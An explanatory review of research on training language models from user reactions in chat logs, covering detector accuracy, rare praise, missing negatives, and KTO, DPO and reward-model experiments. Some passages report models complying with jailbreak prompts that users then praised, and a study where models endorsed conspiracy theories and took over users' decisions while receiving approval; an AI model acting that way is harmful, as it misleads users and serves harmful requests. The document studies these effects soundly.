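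Explicit ratings avoid some of this guesswork, but users rarely give them. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience in AI assistants, counted 65 clicks on "dislike" in about 40,000 sessions. In the same sessions, simple rules flagged 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrasings and 199 complaints. Repeats and rephrasings made up over 90% of negative signals, and they are among the hardest to interpret. Someone who sends the same request for a joke twice may just want a second joke. Users who do give explicit ratings are not always careful, as eBay found with its users' star ratings of translations.

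### How well a detector reads the reactions

A detector's *precision* is the share of the passages it flags that a human annotator also marked, and its *recall* is the share of the human-marked passages that it finds. On the hand-read conversations, the 2024 detector flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched a reaction the annotator had marked, for a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.58. It assigned only 38 of those 58 to the correct category out of five.

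The test was strict because a passage counted only if it lay inside the text the annotator had marked and was at least half as long as that text. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also consider many of the false alarms debatable. They tried to remove weaker detections using the detector's confidence scores, which ran from 1 to 5, but over 96% of cases received the top score.

Liu and colleagues built a harder test by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Seventy-five were the LMSYS conversations already known to contain reactions, so the set cannot be used to estimate how common reactions are in general. The other 34 were a random sample from WildChat. Reactions made up more than half of the users' messages later in the conversations, and very few were praise. Agreement between two annotators (kappa) was 0.74 when they sorted messages into praise, complaint and no reaction,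 and 0.60 when they used all six labels.

The team then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, either the 2024 prompt or a new one with worked examples. The table compares the two prompts on the fully labelled conversations.

| Label | 2024 prompt: precision | 2024 prompt: recall | New prompt: precision | New prompt: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 70% | 100% | 26% | 32% |
| Complaint | 19% | 70% | 30% | 58% |
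| No reaction | 70% | 17% | 80% | 55% |

The new prompt raised overall accuracy from 30% to 55%, mostly because the detector mislabelled fewer ordinary messages as complaints. But the detector got worse at recognising praise, and about three-quarters of the messages it labelled as praise were something else. The percentages for praise are based on few messages because praise is so rare in this set. Even so, a developer choosing by overall accuracy would have picked the prompt that is worse at recognising praise, the label that positives-only fine-tuning depends on.

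Better instructions may help. Kongsilp instructed a detector to check first whether a reaction clearly judged the result, and to score it only if it did, so that polite thanks for a failed attempt would produce no label.

### Why rare praise is easy to contaminate

When complaints far outnumber praise, even a small error rate on complaints can leave much of the positive set mislabelled. Suppose a log contains 15,000 complaints and 1,000 expressions of praise, and the detector labels all the praise correctly but also labels 5% of the complaints as praise. The positive set then contains 1,000 expressions of praise and 750 complaints, so about 43% of it is wrong. With an error rate of 1% the share would be 13%, and with 10% it would be 60%.

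Misreading praise as complaints hardly matters. If the detector did this with 5% of the praise, it would add 50 wrong labels to a negative set of about 15,000.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found no confusion between praise and complaints in their test, but the test was too small to rule out a 5% error rate. Since the annotator had marked only 9 messages as praise, at least 49 of the 58 matched reactions were complaints. A detector that misread 5% of complaints would still get 49 in a row right about 8% of the time. This calculation also doesn't count ordinary messages that the detector mistakes for praise, which would further contaminate the positive set.

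It is harder to estimate how much a positive set that is 43% wrong would hurt a model. In the earlier four-answer example, training on praise improved the model even though only 14% of the praised answers were correct. The outcome depends on whether the wrong labels are scattered or favour one kind of bad answer, on the training objective, and on the quality of the starting model. Reading logs can help show whether the wrong labels are scattered, but measuring their effect would require training a model on them.

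### What users praise

Liu and colleagues looked for patterns in the requests that led to praise. From each log, they took 1,000 user messages whose answers drew praise, 1,000 whose answers drew complaints and 1,000 at random, and scored them for toxicity with Perspective, an automatic rating tool. In both logs, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the other two groups. Reading examples, they found that users tended to praise a model for answering an improper request instead of refusing it.

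They also scored prompts on seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world relevance. The table gives the average scores, with creativity separated from the other six.

| Log | Reaction to the answer | All seven qualities | Creativity | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Random sample | 0.311 | 0.210 | 0.328 |
| LMSYS | Complaint | 0.231 | 0.166 | 0.242 |
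| LMSYS | Praise | 0.181 | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| WildChat | Random sample | 0.314 | 0.236 | 0.327 |
| WildChat | Complaint | 0.317 | 0.254 | 0.327 |
| WildChat | Praise | 0.331 | 0.546 | 0.295 |

In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise had the lowest quality. Many of them were *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model do something it was trained to refuse. In these cases, users praised the model partly to encourage it to continue with a harmful task.

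In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, but only because of their creativity scores. Without creativity, they score below the random sample. They were also less specific than random prompts (0.168 against 0.242) and scored lower on technical accuracy (0.128 against 0.220). These results don't strongly support Liu and colleagues' suggestion that users were praising good answers to concrete, challenging requests. It seems more likely that people who ask for stories and other creative work tend to say thank you. Training on their praise would give the model a lot of practice at creative requests and little at technical ones.

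Both comparisons rely on an automatic detector to choose the praised group. If most of that group was not really praise, the true differences could be larger or quite different. Both also score the toxicity of the users' prompts, not the model's answers, so praise after a toxic prompt does not prove that the model did anything harmful. The link to compliance comes from reading examples, without a count.

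In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such effects received a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline.

Users can approve of a response that does harm. In a separate set of conversations, some users thanked the model while adopting conspiracy theories it had endorsed. Others sent personal messages the model had drafted and immediately regretted doing so. A thumbs up records what the user thinks at the time, so it can miss harm that comes later or goes unnoticed.

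Users who click the button may differ from those who don't, so the higher approval rate may not hold for everyone. Severe cases were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were more common in discussions of relationships and lifestyle, where a developer has particular reason to be careful with approval ratings.

### Complaints about errors and complaints about taste

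Most complaints were about answers the model gave, not about refusals. Liu and colleagues grouped similar answers and looked for clusters of refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and their share was about the same whether the user had praised the answer, complained or done neither.

Users may complain about good answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been excellent, but the user had left out a requirement. The next person who asks may want cheese. Training that uses only whether feedback is positive or negative would still make the model less likely to give the first recipe to anyone who asks for pasta.

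In the five-category scheme, the vegan request is a correction with details, one of the two categories that the same team had kept as negative examples in 2024. So even a developer who keeps only explicit corrections will penalise some good answers.

To find out how common such cases are, the team extracted complaints from a collection of open chat logs and used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to classify whether each would help improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. They instructed it to count factual errors, logical flaws, safety problems and missing crucial information as relevant to everyone. They told it to exclude matters of taste, such as "make it shorter", and requirements that applied only to the user who complained. The model classified 47.9% of the complaints as relevant.

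A human annotator reviewed 165 of these verdicts and marked 86.1% as correct, 7.3% as incorrect and 6.7% as too unfamiliar to judge. The filter was therefore right on about 92% of the verdicts the annotator could judge. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the annotator saw the model's verdict and reasoning before deciding. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had removed all praise before filtering, so the result does not measure how much of the praise reflects personal taste.

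The complaints that failed the filter, roughly half of the total, may still be useful. A single request for a shorter answer may be a matter of taste, but if most users who ask a certain question then ask for a shorter answer, the model's usual answer is too long. The filter assessed each complaint separately, so it could not detect this pattern. A developer could detect it by counting how often the same complaint follows the same kind of request, but would need to know what the users had asked for, which a minus does not record.

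### What silence hides

Many users who dislike an answer never say so. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a sample of 100 conversations with the 2019 self-feeding chatbot, in which annotators found 48 errors but only 11 user reactions to them.

The problem is worse for behaviour such as copying or sharing an answer. Copying suggests approval, but no matching action shows disapproval, so the log has *missing negatives*. A developer who treats every uncopied answer as bad will mislabel many good ones. These errors are uneven because of *selection bias*: users react to some kinds of answer more often than others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* gives the example of users who copy a good answer to a factual question but seldom copy a reply in open-ended conversation, however much they like it. A reward model trained on the raw log would learn to give conversational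 replies low scores.

The paper's method, ImplicitRM, deals with both problems by estimating two probabilities for each answer. One is the probability *s* that the user was satisfied, and the other is the probability *t* that the user would act on that satisfaction, for example by copying the answer. The user copies the answer only if both conditions hold, which happens with probability *st*. If the user did not copy it, the probability that they were satisfied anyway is

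s(1 − t) / (1 − st).

Suppose *s* is 0.8 for both a factual answer and a conversational reply, but *t* is 0.9 for the answer and 0.25 for the reply. If the user copies neither, the probability that the user was satisfied anyway is about 0.29 for the answer and 0.75 for the reply. ImplicitRM then trains the reward model as if the answer were 29% good and the reply 75% good, instead of counting both as bad. During training, it alternates between updating its estimates of *s* and *t* and updating these weights.

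To imitate a log of clicks, the researchers hid labels in three datasets with known ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model's scores explained. The middle column shows the best result from 14 existing methods for biased, incomplete or noisy labels.

| Dataset | Silence counted as disapproval | Best existing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
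| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Existing methods already achieved most of the improvement, so a developer gains a lot by not treating silence as disapproval. Both parts of the correction mattered. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell to 0.68 when the researchers stopped the method from allowing for users who are satisfied but silent, and to 0.65 when they stopped it from learning which answers invite a reaction. They also used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model. It scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, when trained with ImplicitRM, and 0.84 when trained with a reward model that counted silence as disapproval.

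Real logs would be harder to work with than the simulation, where the chance of a reaction depended on whether the answer was good, not on the kind of request. The experiment therefore did not directly test the contrast between factual questions and conversation. A real log also shows only the product *st*. If users copy a tenth of a certain kind of answer, they may like all of those answers and copy one in ten, or like only one in ten and copy every one they like. The paper's proof that its method is unbiased holds only if the estimated probabilities of satisfaction and reaction are correct, which the log alone cannot confirm.

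ImplicitRM also treats every positive reaction as real approval. It can recover some of the approval users never expressed, but it would still count a misread complaint or a jailbreaker's encouragement as a success.

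## Training experiments on recorded conversations: gains and losses

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that training on users' reactions improved models, while Liu and colleagues warned that it can degrade them. Their disagreement rests on a few training runs. Mistral-7B improved in both teams' experiments. The dispute is about another model, Vicuna-7B, and one of the two benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used.

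### What the two teams did

Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with three models that had only been pretrained: Mistral-7B and two small Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 8,448 answers from LMSYS-Chat-1M that users had praised. They then trained Mistral further with KTO on the praised answers and a sample of the answers that users had explicitly corrected. They used only a sample because the full set of complaints would have far outnumbered the praised answers.

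The researchers compared each trained model with the original model it was trained from. Both wrote the next reply in conversations from OpenAssistant, a separate collection of dialogues, and judges picked the better reply. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won, so 50% means no change.

Liu and colleagues ran KTO on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, training each model once on reactions from LMSYS-Chat-1M and once on reactions from WildChat. Vicuna had already been fine-tuned to chat, so it started well ahead of Mistral. They don't mention fine-tuning either model on praise before KTO. The runs were a baseline for their own method, which uses the content of complaints, and they discuss the runs in a single sentence of the results section.

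Liu and colleagues used two sets of test questions. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, averaging 92 tokens, that people wrote to cover common kinds of request. WildBench has 1,024 requests, averaging 499 tokens, from the same source as WildChat, though none of them appear in WildChat. To save money, they used a random 500 of the WildBench requests.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average mark. WildBench normally subtracts 5 from the average mark and multiplies the result by 20, so a mark of 5 becomes 0 and lower marks become negative. Liu and colleagues don't state their formula. If they used the normal one, Vicuna's starting score of 26.0 corresponds to an average mark of 6.3.

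The table covers both experiments. The three win rates in a cell come from two open reward models, Eurus-RM-7b and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, and from GPT-4, in that order.

| Experiment | Model | Training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Random chats | Win rate | 50% | 64%, 68%, 75% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Praised answers | Win rate | 50% | 70%, 72%, 78% |
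| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Praised answers, then KTO | Win rate | 50% | 74%, 75%, 79% |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | KTO, LMSYS | MT-Bench | 3.09 | 3.88 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | KTO, WildChat | MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.08 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | KTO, LMSYS | WildBench | −19.01 | −18.81 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | KTO, WildChat | WildBench | −19.01 | 11.72 |
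| Liu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | KTO, LMSYS | MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.09 |
| Liu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | KTO, WildChat | MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.15 |
| Liu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | KTO, LMSYS | WildBench | 26.0 | 21.33 |
| Liu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | KTO, WildChat | WildBench | 26.0 | 24.29 |

Five of the eight scores from Liu and colleagues rose, one stayed the same and two fell. Both drops were in Vicuna's WildBench scores, and they are the only experimental evidence for the statement about degradation in the paper's introduction.

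### Most of the 2024 gain came from seeing any chats at all

As a control, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on the same number of conversations drawn from the log without regard to how users had reacted (the random chats in the table). That alone raised the win rate to between 64% and 75%. The gain over 50% was 70% as large as the gain from praised answers with Eurus-RM-7b as the judge, 82% with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM and 89% with GPT-4.

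This makes sense because a model that has only been pretrained keeps generating text after it has answered a question, and almost any set of chats will train it to stop. The logged answers also came from chat models that were better at answering users than Mistral was. Liu and colleagues report that Vicuna-13B wrote the answers in 54% of the LMSYS conversations. Training Mistral to imitate those answers gives it some of Vicuna's skill, whether or not users liked them.

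Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared each trained model only with the untrained one. The usual formula for paired comparisons can be used to estimate roughly how the trained models would have done against each other. By this estimate, the model trained on praised answers would beat the one trained on random chats about 54% to 57% of the time. A model also trained with KTO would beat the one trained on praised answers alone about 51% to 55% of the time.

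These advantages are small, although they are in the same direction for all three judges. The paper's significance tests compare each trained model with the untrained one, so they don't test these differences. The paper also has no control for the KTO step, which added more training as well as complaints. Further training on praise alone might have helped as much.

The choice of judge mattered more for the Pythia models. A human annotator compared 100 pairs of replies for each model without knowing which version wrote which reply. The trained version won 69% of the time for the smaller Pythia model, 81.5% for the larger one and 77% for Mistral, and the results were similar with GPT-4 as the judge. But the trained Pythia models won only 31% and 38% of the time with Eurus-RM-7b as the judge, and 48% and 60% with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM.

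Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that the reward models had learned only from stronger models' answers and so judged weak models' answers inaccurately. This is plausible because the human judge agreed with GPT-4. But a developer who relied on Eurus-RM-7b would have concluded that training on praise had degraded both small models.

### How firm is the fall?

Liu and colleagues ran their other training methods five times each and report a spread for each result. They give no spread for the KTO results and leave KTO out of the significance tests in the appendix. For Vicuna on WildBench, the other methods have spreads of 1.2 to 3.4 points. If KTO varied as much from run to run, the 1.7-point drop with WildChat data could easily be chance. The 4.7-point drop with LMSYS data is less likely to be chance, but a single run could still produce it if KTO's spread were near 3.4 points.

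The appendix also hints at how noisy the scores are. It reports new scores for three of the WildChat-trained Vicuna models, from a comparison of two judge prompts. With the prompt used for the main results, these scores are 1.8, 3.1 and 3.7 points higher than in the main table. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a different sample of questions. Whatever the cause, results under the same labels differed by nearly as much as the larger fall.

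Switching from MT-Bench's judge prompt to WildBench's own lowered the same three models' scores by about 26 points, from around 30 to below 5. The models' ranking hardly changed, so comparisons within one table are safer than the absolute figures. On the normal scale, the larger fall is from an average of 6.30 to 6.07 out of 10.

An LLM judge may also miss what a user cared about. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had a model repair each answer twice, once with a comment about the error and once without. They kept the cases where only the repair with the comment had removed the error, so a good judge should always prefer that repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred it in 80.9% of cases when a small model had made the repairs, but in only 54.6% when a large model had.

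With real users' complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%. The judge could also call a tie, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The results for real complaints are also less certain, because human and automatic checks of which repairs had worked agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors).

A general judge can therefore overlook a correction that a user asked for and reward a difference in style. This could hide a real improvement from training on user reactions or make a harmless change of style look like a small decline in quality, but it isn't evidence that Vicuna improved.

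Vicuna's WildBench score also fell when training used the content of the feedback, not just its polarity. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to address users' complaints, it scored 24.47 with LMSYS data and 23.38 with WildChat data. Both scores are below the 26.0 it had before this training, and the WildChat score is also below KTO's. So discarding the feedback's content can't be the only cause of Vicuna's lower scores on this benchmark.

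The evidence weakly supports the claim that polarity-only training can degrade a model. Both falls are modest, and while one is probably real, the other may be noise. Liu and colleagues call the KTO results as a whole "mixed", which describes the results in the table more accurately than their introduction does.

### Why Mistral gained where Vicuna lost

The starting model is the best-supported explanation, because a later experiment bears on it directly. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the logged ChatGPT answers in WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat conversations with signs of user feedback. They used no labels, just as in the training on random chats that had helped Mistral. But Qwen3-4B was newer, and its makers had already trained it thoroughly to follow instructions.

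| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Wins against a fixed opponent, adjusted for length | 37.9 | 18.9 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | Mathematics and coding | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 58.1 | 51.2 |

Imitating logged answers helped a model that couldn't yet chat but badly hurt one that already chatted better than many of the models in the log. Some of the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the answers' age from the effect of users' dissatisfaction with many of them. But it shows that training on a log can degrade a model even when the training doesn't use approval or disapproval.

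The conversations themselves were still usable. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on them with a method that draws on the user's next message. The model's AlpacaEval score rose to 46.1, but its score on hard prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

Old answers explain less of what happened to Vicuna-7B. Most of the LMSYS answers came from a larger Vicuna model, and the WildChat answers came from ChatGPT models that were stronger than either Vicuna model, so imitating them should not have hurt much. But KTO also lowers the probability of answers that drew complaints, and because other models wrote those answers, many of them may be ones that Vicuna-7B would rarely give. When training suppresses answers that were already unlikely, probability tends to shift towards the answers the model was already most likely to give, good or bad. Nobody has checked whether that happened here.

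Both models did better on both benchmarks when trained on WildChat data than on LMSYS data. WildChat may contain better answers, or its praise may be a more reliable sign of a good answer, since much of the praise in LMSYS followed jailbreaks. WildBench requests also resemble WildChat's, which could explain the advantage on that benchmark, but it would not explain the advantage on MT-Bench, which covers the kinds of question common in LMSYS.

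Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted only explicit corrections as complaints, while Liu and colleagues also included rephrased requests and requests for clarification in their negative category. In Liu and colleagues' hand-labelled test, only about a quarter of the messages their detector marked as praise were praise. If the detector was similarly inaccurate on their training data, KTO promoted many answers that nobody had praised. That should weaken the effect of the labels, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would get worse, and Mistral improved with the same labels.

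The balance of the labels and the training settings could matter just as much. In the original KTO experiments, halving the weight on good examples lowered one reasoning score to well below its starting point. Complaints far outnumber praise in LMSYS. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed some of the complaints, while Liu and colleagues don't report what they did about the imbalance. Too high a learning rate can also make KTO lower the probability of good and bad answers alike. Liu and colleagues don't give their learning rate for KTO, but for ordinary fine-tuning they used 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used for both fine-tuning and KTO.

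MT-Bench has short questions like those common in chat logs, while WildBench has long, detailed ones. The LMSYS prompts whose answers drew praise were less specific and less technical than average. Training on them may make a model slightly worse at long technical requests but no worse at short ones, which would match Vicuna's results on both tests. This effect would not explain why Mistral's WildBench score rose by 31 points with WildChat data, unless a model that starts with such a low score gains more from learning to chat than it loses from the choice of prompts.

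A simple control could separate most of these explanations. A team could repeat the KTO run on Vicuna with the same answers but shuffled plus and minus labels. If Vicuna's performance dropped just as much, the cause would be the logged answers or the training settings, not the users' reactions. A smaller drop would mean that the reactions themselves did harm. Neither paper includes this test. The comparison using random chats comes closest, but it tests imitation, not KTO.

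### Experiments on newer models

The answers in the public logs come from older models, which is a problem for anyone repeating these experiments with a newer one. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept the user messages from WildChat and replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This suits a method that learns from what users said, but not one that only labels each reply good or bad, because a complaint about ChatGPT's answer is no evidence that Llama's answer was bad. Jin and colleagues also argue that feedback should not be reduced to "coarse binary labels".

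In one version of the *WildFeedback* dataset (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the rejected answer in each pair is the original one that the user complained about. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer from a summary of what the user seemed to want. Three instruction-tuned models, Phi 3, LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2, all improved on three benchmarks after training on these pairs, so training on material from chat logs does not always hurt a tuned model. Phi 3's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, for example, rose from 24.3% to 34.9%.

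But here too, a control without user data produced most of the gain. Shi and colleagues took 20,000 prompts from a standard dataset and had GPT-4 write two answers to each and choose between them. After training on those pairs, Phi 3 scored 32.5%. On the same measure, Qwen 2 scored 40.6% with the control, slightly higher than its 39.4% with the user data.

A model can also get worse when it learns from reactions to its own answers. In Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, simulated users commented on answers by Qwen3-8B and phi-4, and each model revised its answers in line with the comments. The team then trained the models either to imitate the revisions or with DPO on pairs of original and revised answers. Across two models, two training methods and four groups of tasks, ten of the sixteen scores fell and six rose. The largest drop was from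 46.5 to 32.6, for phi-4 trained with DPO and tested on tasks with a long input and a short output. Because the users were simulated and the training used the content of their comments, this is only indirect evidence about polarity. Still, the falls can't be due to training on old answers from other models or to discarding the content of the feedback.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing polarity on its own. To avoid training a chat model on the log's old answers, they trained a reward model on the log and used it to score a newer model's own answers. From each user's next message, they kept only a rating of how satisfied the user seemed, from 1 (outright rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). They discarded messages that gave no clear sign either way, which left 186,000 labelled answers from WildChat.

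The reward model estimates the probabilities that the reaction to an answer would be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, an answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6.

Open praise was as rare as in the other studies. It appeared in about 1% of a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, while negative feedback appeared in 17%. To compensate, Peng and colleagues counted a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive, since it suggests that the user is engaged. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had counted many such questions as negative feedback because they classed them as requests for clarification.

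They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts from another dataset. In the offline version, the model wrote four answers to each prompt before training, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a training pair. In the online version, the model wrote eight new answers per prompt during training. For comparison, they repeated the online version with ArmoRM, a reward model trained on conventional preference data. The last column of the table averages six benchmarks, including three that the table doesn't list.

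| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 33.1 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Offline, WildReward | 48.6 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| Online, ArmoRM | 49.4 | 37.9 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| Online, WildReward | 51.6 | 41.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 |

Online training with WildReward improved scores on all six benchmarks, more than training with a reward model built from ordinary preference data did. This is the clearest gain from training on users' satisfaction in a model that was already well trained. Offline training barely helped. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the model moving away from the answers it was learning from, though the online version also had twice as many answers to choose from. The results fit the older theory from machine translation that a separate estimate of the reward helps because it can score answers no user has seen.

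The gain depended on information that a plus or minus lacks. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request, and approval or disapproval alone would mark such a refusal as a bad answer. Peng and colleagues had another language model look for these cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the total. They tested the effect by having a smaller reward model choose between a refusal and a compliant answer. It chose the refusal for 90.4% of harmful requests with the corrections, compared with 28.5%, well below chance, without them.

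The corrections made the reward model worse on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right choice. It chose that answer 72.0% of the time with the corrections and 97.0% without them. The exact size of the corrections' effect is uncertain, because leaving out a second cleaning step along with the corrections brought the figure for harmful requests back up to 39.7%. Llama's gains came from a reward model trained on the corrected labels, and none of the six benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. A chat model trained using the uncorrected labels might have scored just as well on all six while learning to comply with requests it should refuse.

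## Experiments that compare approval labels with what users said

Vicuna-7B's WildBench score fell when Liu and colleagues trained it on answers that addressed users' complaints, much as it had with KTO. This counts against the idea that training on approval and disapproval labels alone does harm because it discards what users said. If that were the reason, keeping their words should have prevented the harm.

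The cleanest test would train two copies of a model on the same logged answers, one with each complaint reduced to a disapproval label and the other with the complaint's full text. Researchers have run similar experiments, but not this exact one. Most of these experiments compare training that uses the text of complaints with training that ignores complaints. A few include a right-or-wrong score, but it comes from an answer key or another model, so it is more reliable than a user's reaction.

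### Rewriting the answers that drew complaints

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than most of the models in the logs, write replacements for answers that users had criticised. It wrote one set from the request, the old answer and the complaint, and another from the request alone. As a control, it also answered requests from randomly chosen conversations, again from the request alone. The team then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to imitate 20,000 of the new answers of each kind. The table gives the average scores over five runs.

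| Benchmark | Model and log | Random conversations | Criticised answers, complaint hidden | Criticised answers, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench | Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
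| WildBench | Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench | Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildChat | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it lowered all four scores by 4 to 20 points. Most of these gaps are much larger than the spread between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

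The column with the complaint hidden is close to a test of polarity, because the negative label determines which conversations go into the training data and the wording of the complaint isn't used. Compared with random conversations, this selection helped Vicuna a little on MT-Bench and hurt Mistral by about as much. On WildBench it made almost no difference, except for Mistral with WildChat data, where it lowered the score by 4.5 points. Knowing only that a user had complained about an answer was therefore not much use for choosing training data.

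Liu and colleagues suggest that the complaint's content hurts performance on WildBench because requests there already spell out what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article and then complains that it isn't in French. The rewritten answer is in French, but the request in the training example still doesn't mention French. A model that imitates many such examples learns to add things users didn't ask for.

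A comparison the team made before training fits this explanation. A reward model chose between GPT-4o-mini's two versions of each answer. When it was given both the request and the complaint, it preferred the version written with the complaint 48% of the time for LMSYS and 44% for WildChat. When it was given only the request, as the fine-tuned models were, the figures dropped to 19% and 9%.

The logs contain a similar pattern. After a complaint, the original chat model usually tried again. The reward model scored the second attempt higher than the first in 58% of LMSYS cases and 74% of WildChat cases when its input included the complaint, but in only 25% and 29% when it didn't. An answer can be better for the user who complained even if it is a worse reply to the original request.

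The experiment may also overstate the harm done by including the complaint. In one version, GPT-4o-mini received both the complaint and the old answer, which usually came from a weaker model, while in the other it received neither. GPT-4o-mini may have kept the length and structure of the poor old answer, so some of the loss on WildBench could come from that answer rather than the complaint.

### A similar test in which the complaint helped

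Jin and colleagues ran a closely related comparison in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instead of a stronger model, rewrote its own answers. They trained it with DPO on pairs of original and rewritten answers. In one version, Llama was given its original answer and the user's follow-up message, and in the other it wrote a new answer from scratch.

They also trained Llama with a reward model that scored 64 candidate answers to each request. One version used a generic score. The other gave the reward model a *persona*, a short summary of what the user's past conversations suggested they liked.

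UserEval, in the table below, is the paper's own test. An LLM judge uses a real user's earlier conversations to predict whether that user would prefer the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original answer.

| Training | UserEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites that used the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
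| Generic reward model | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

In this experiment, the user's follow-up helped, most clearly on UserEval, which tests for what a particular user would like. But rewrites made without the follow-up produced about 70% of the gain on UserEval and over 95% of it on the two general benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the gap between rewrites made with and without the follow-up is 0.5 points with the length adjustment and 7.5 points without it, so the follow-up may have mainly made answers longer.

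The generic reward model used no user reactions, but Llama trained with it scored more than twice as high on AlpacaEval as Llama trained on either kind of rewrite. Adding the persona raised the UserEval score by 3.4 points and changed the general benchmarks by less than one point. What users said seems to be most useful for pleasing those users, while a good generic reward score does more for general quality. Jin and colleagues did not compare their methods with training on users' approval and disapproval alone, so their results don't show how well that would have worked.

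Filtering may explain why the follow-up helped here but hurt on WildBench. Jin and colleagues discarded every rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer, then used a second filter to remove low-quality examples. Liu and colleagues describe no such filtering. In Jin's experiment, training on the filtered rewrites raised scores by 23.4 points on UserEval and 17.7 on the general benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without filtering.

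The two teams also used different training methods. Liu's team trained its model only to imitate the rewrites, which Jin's team found worked less well than training on pairs. Each pair contrasts a rewrite with the answer it replaced, so the model can learn what changed.

### The dispute over LLM judges

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the disappointing results with feedback content. They argued that the complaints had helped, but that automatic judges had not detected the improvement.

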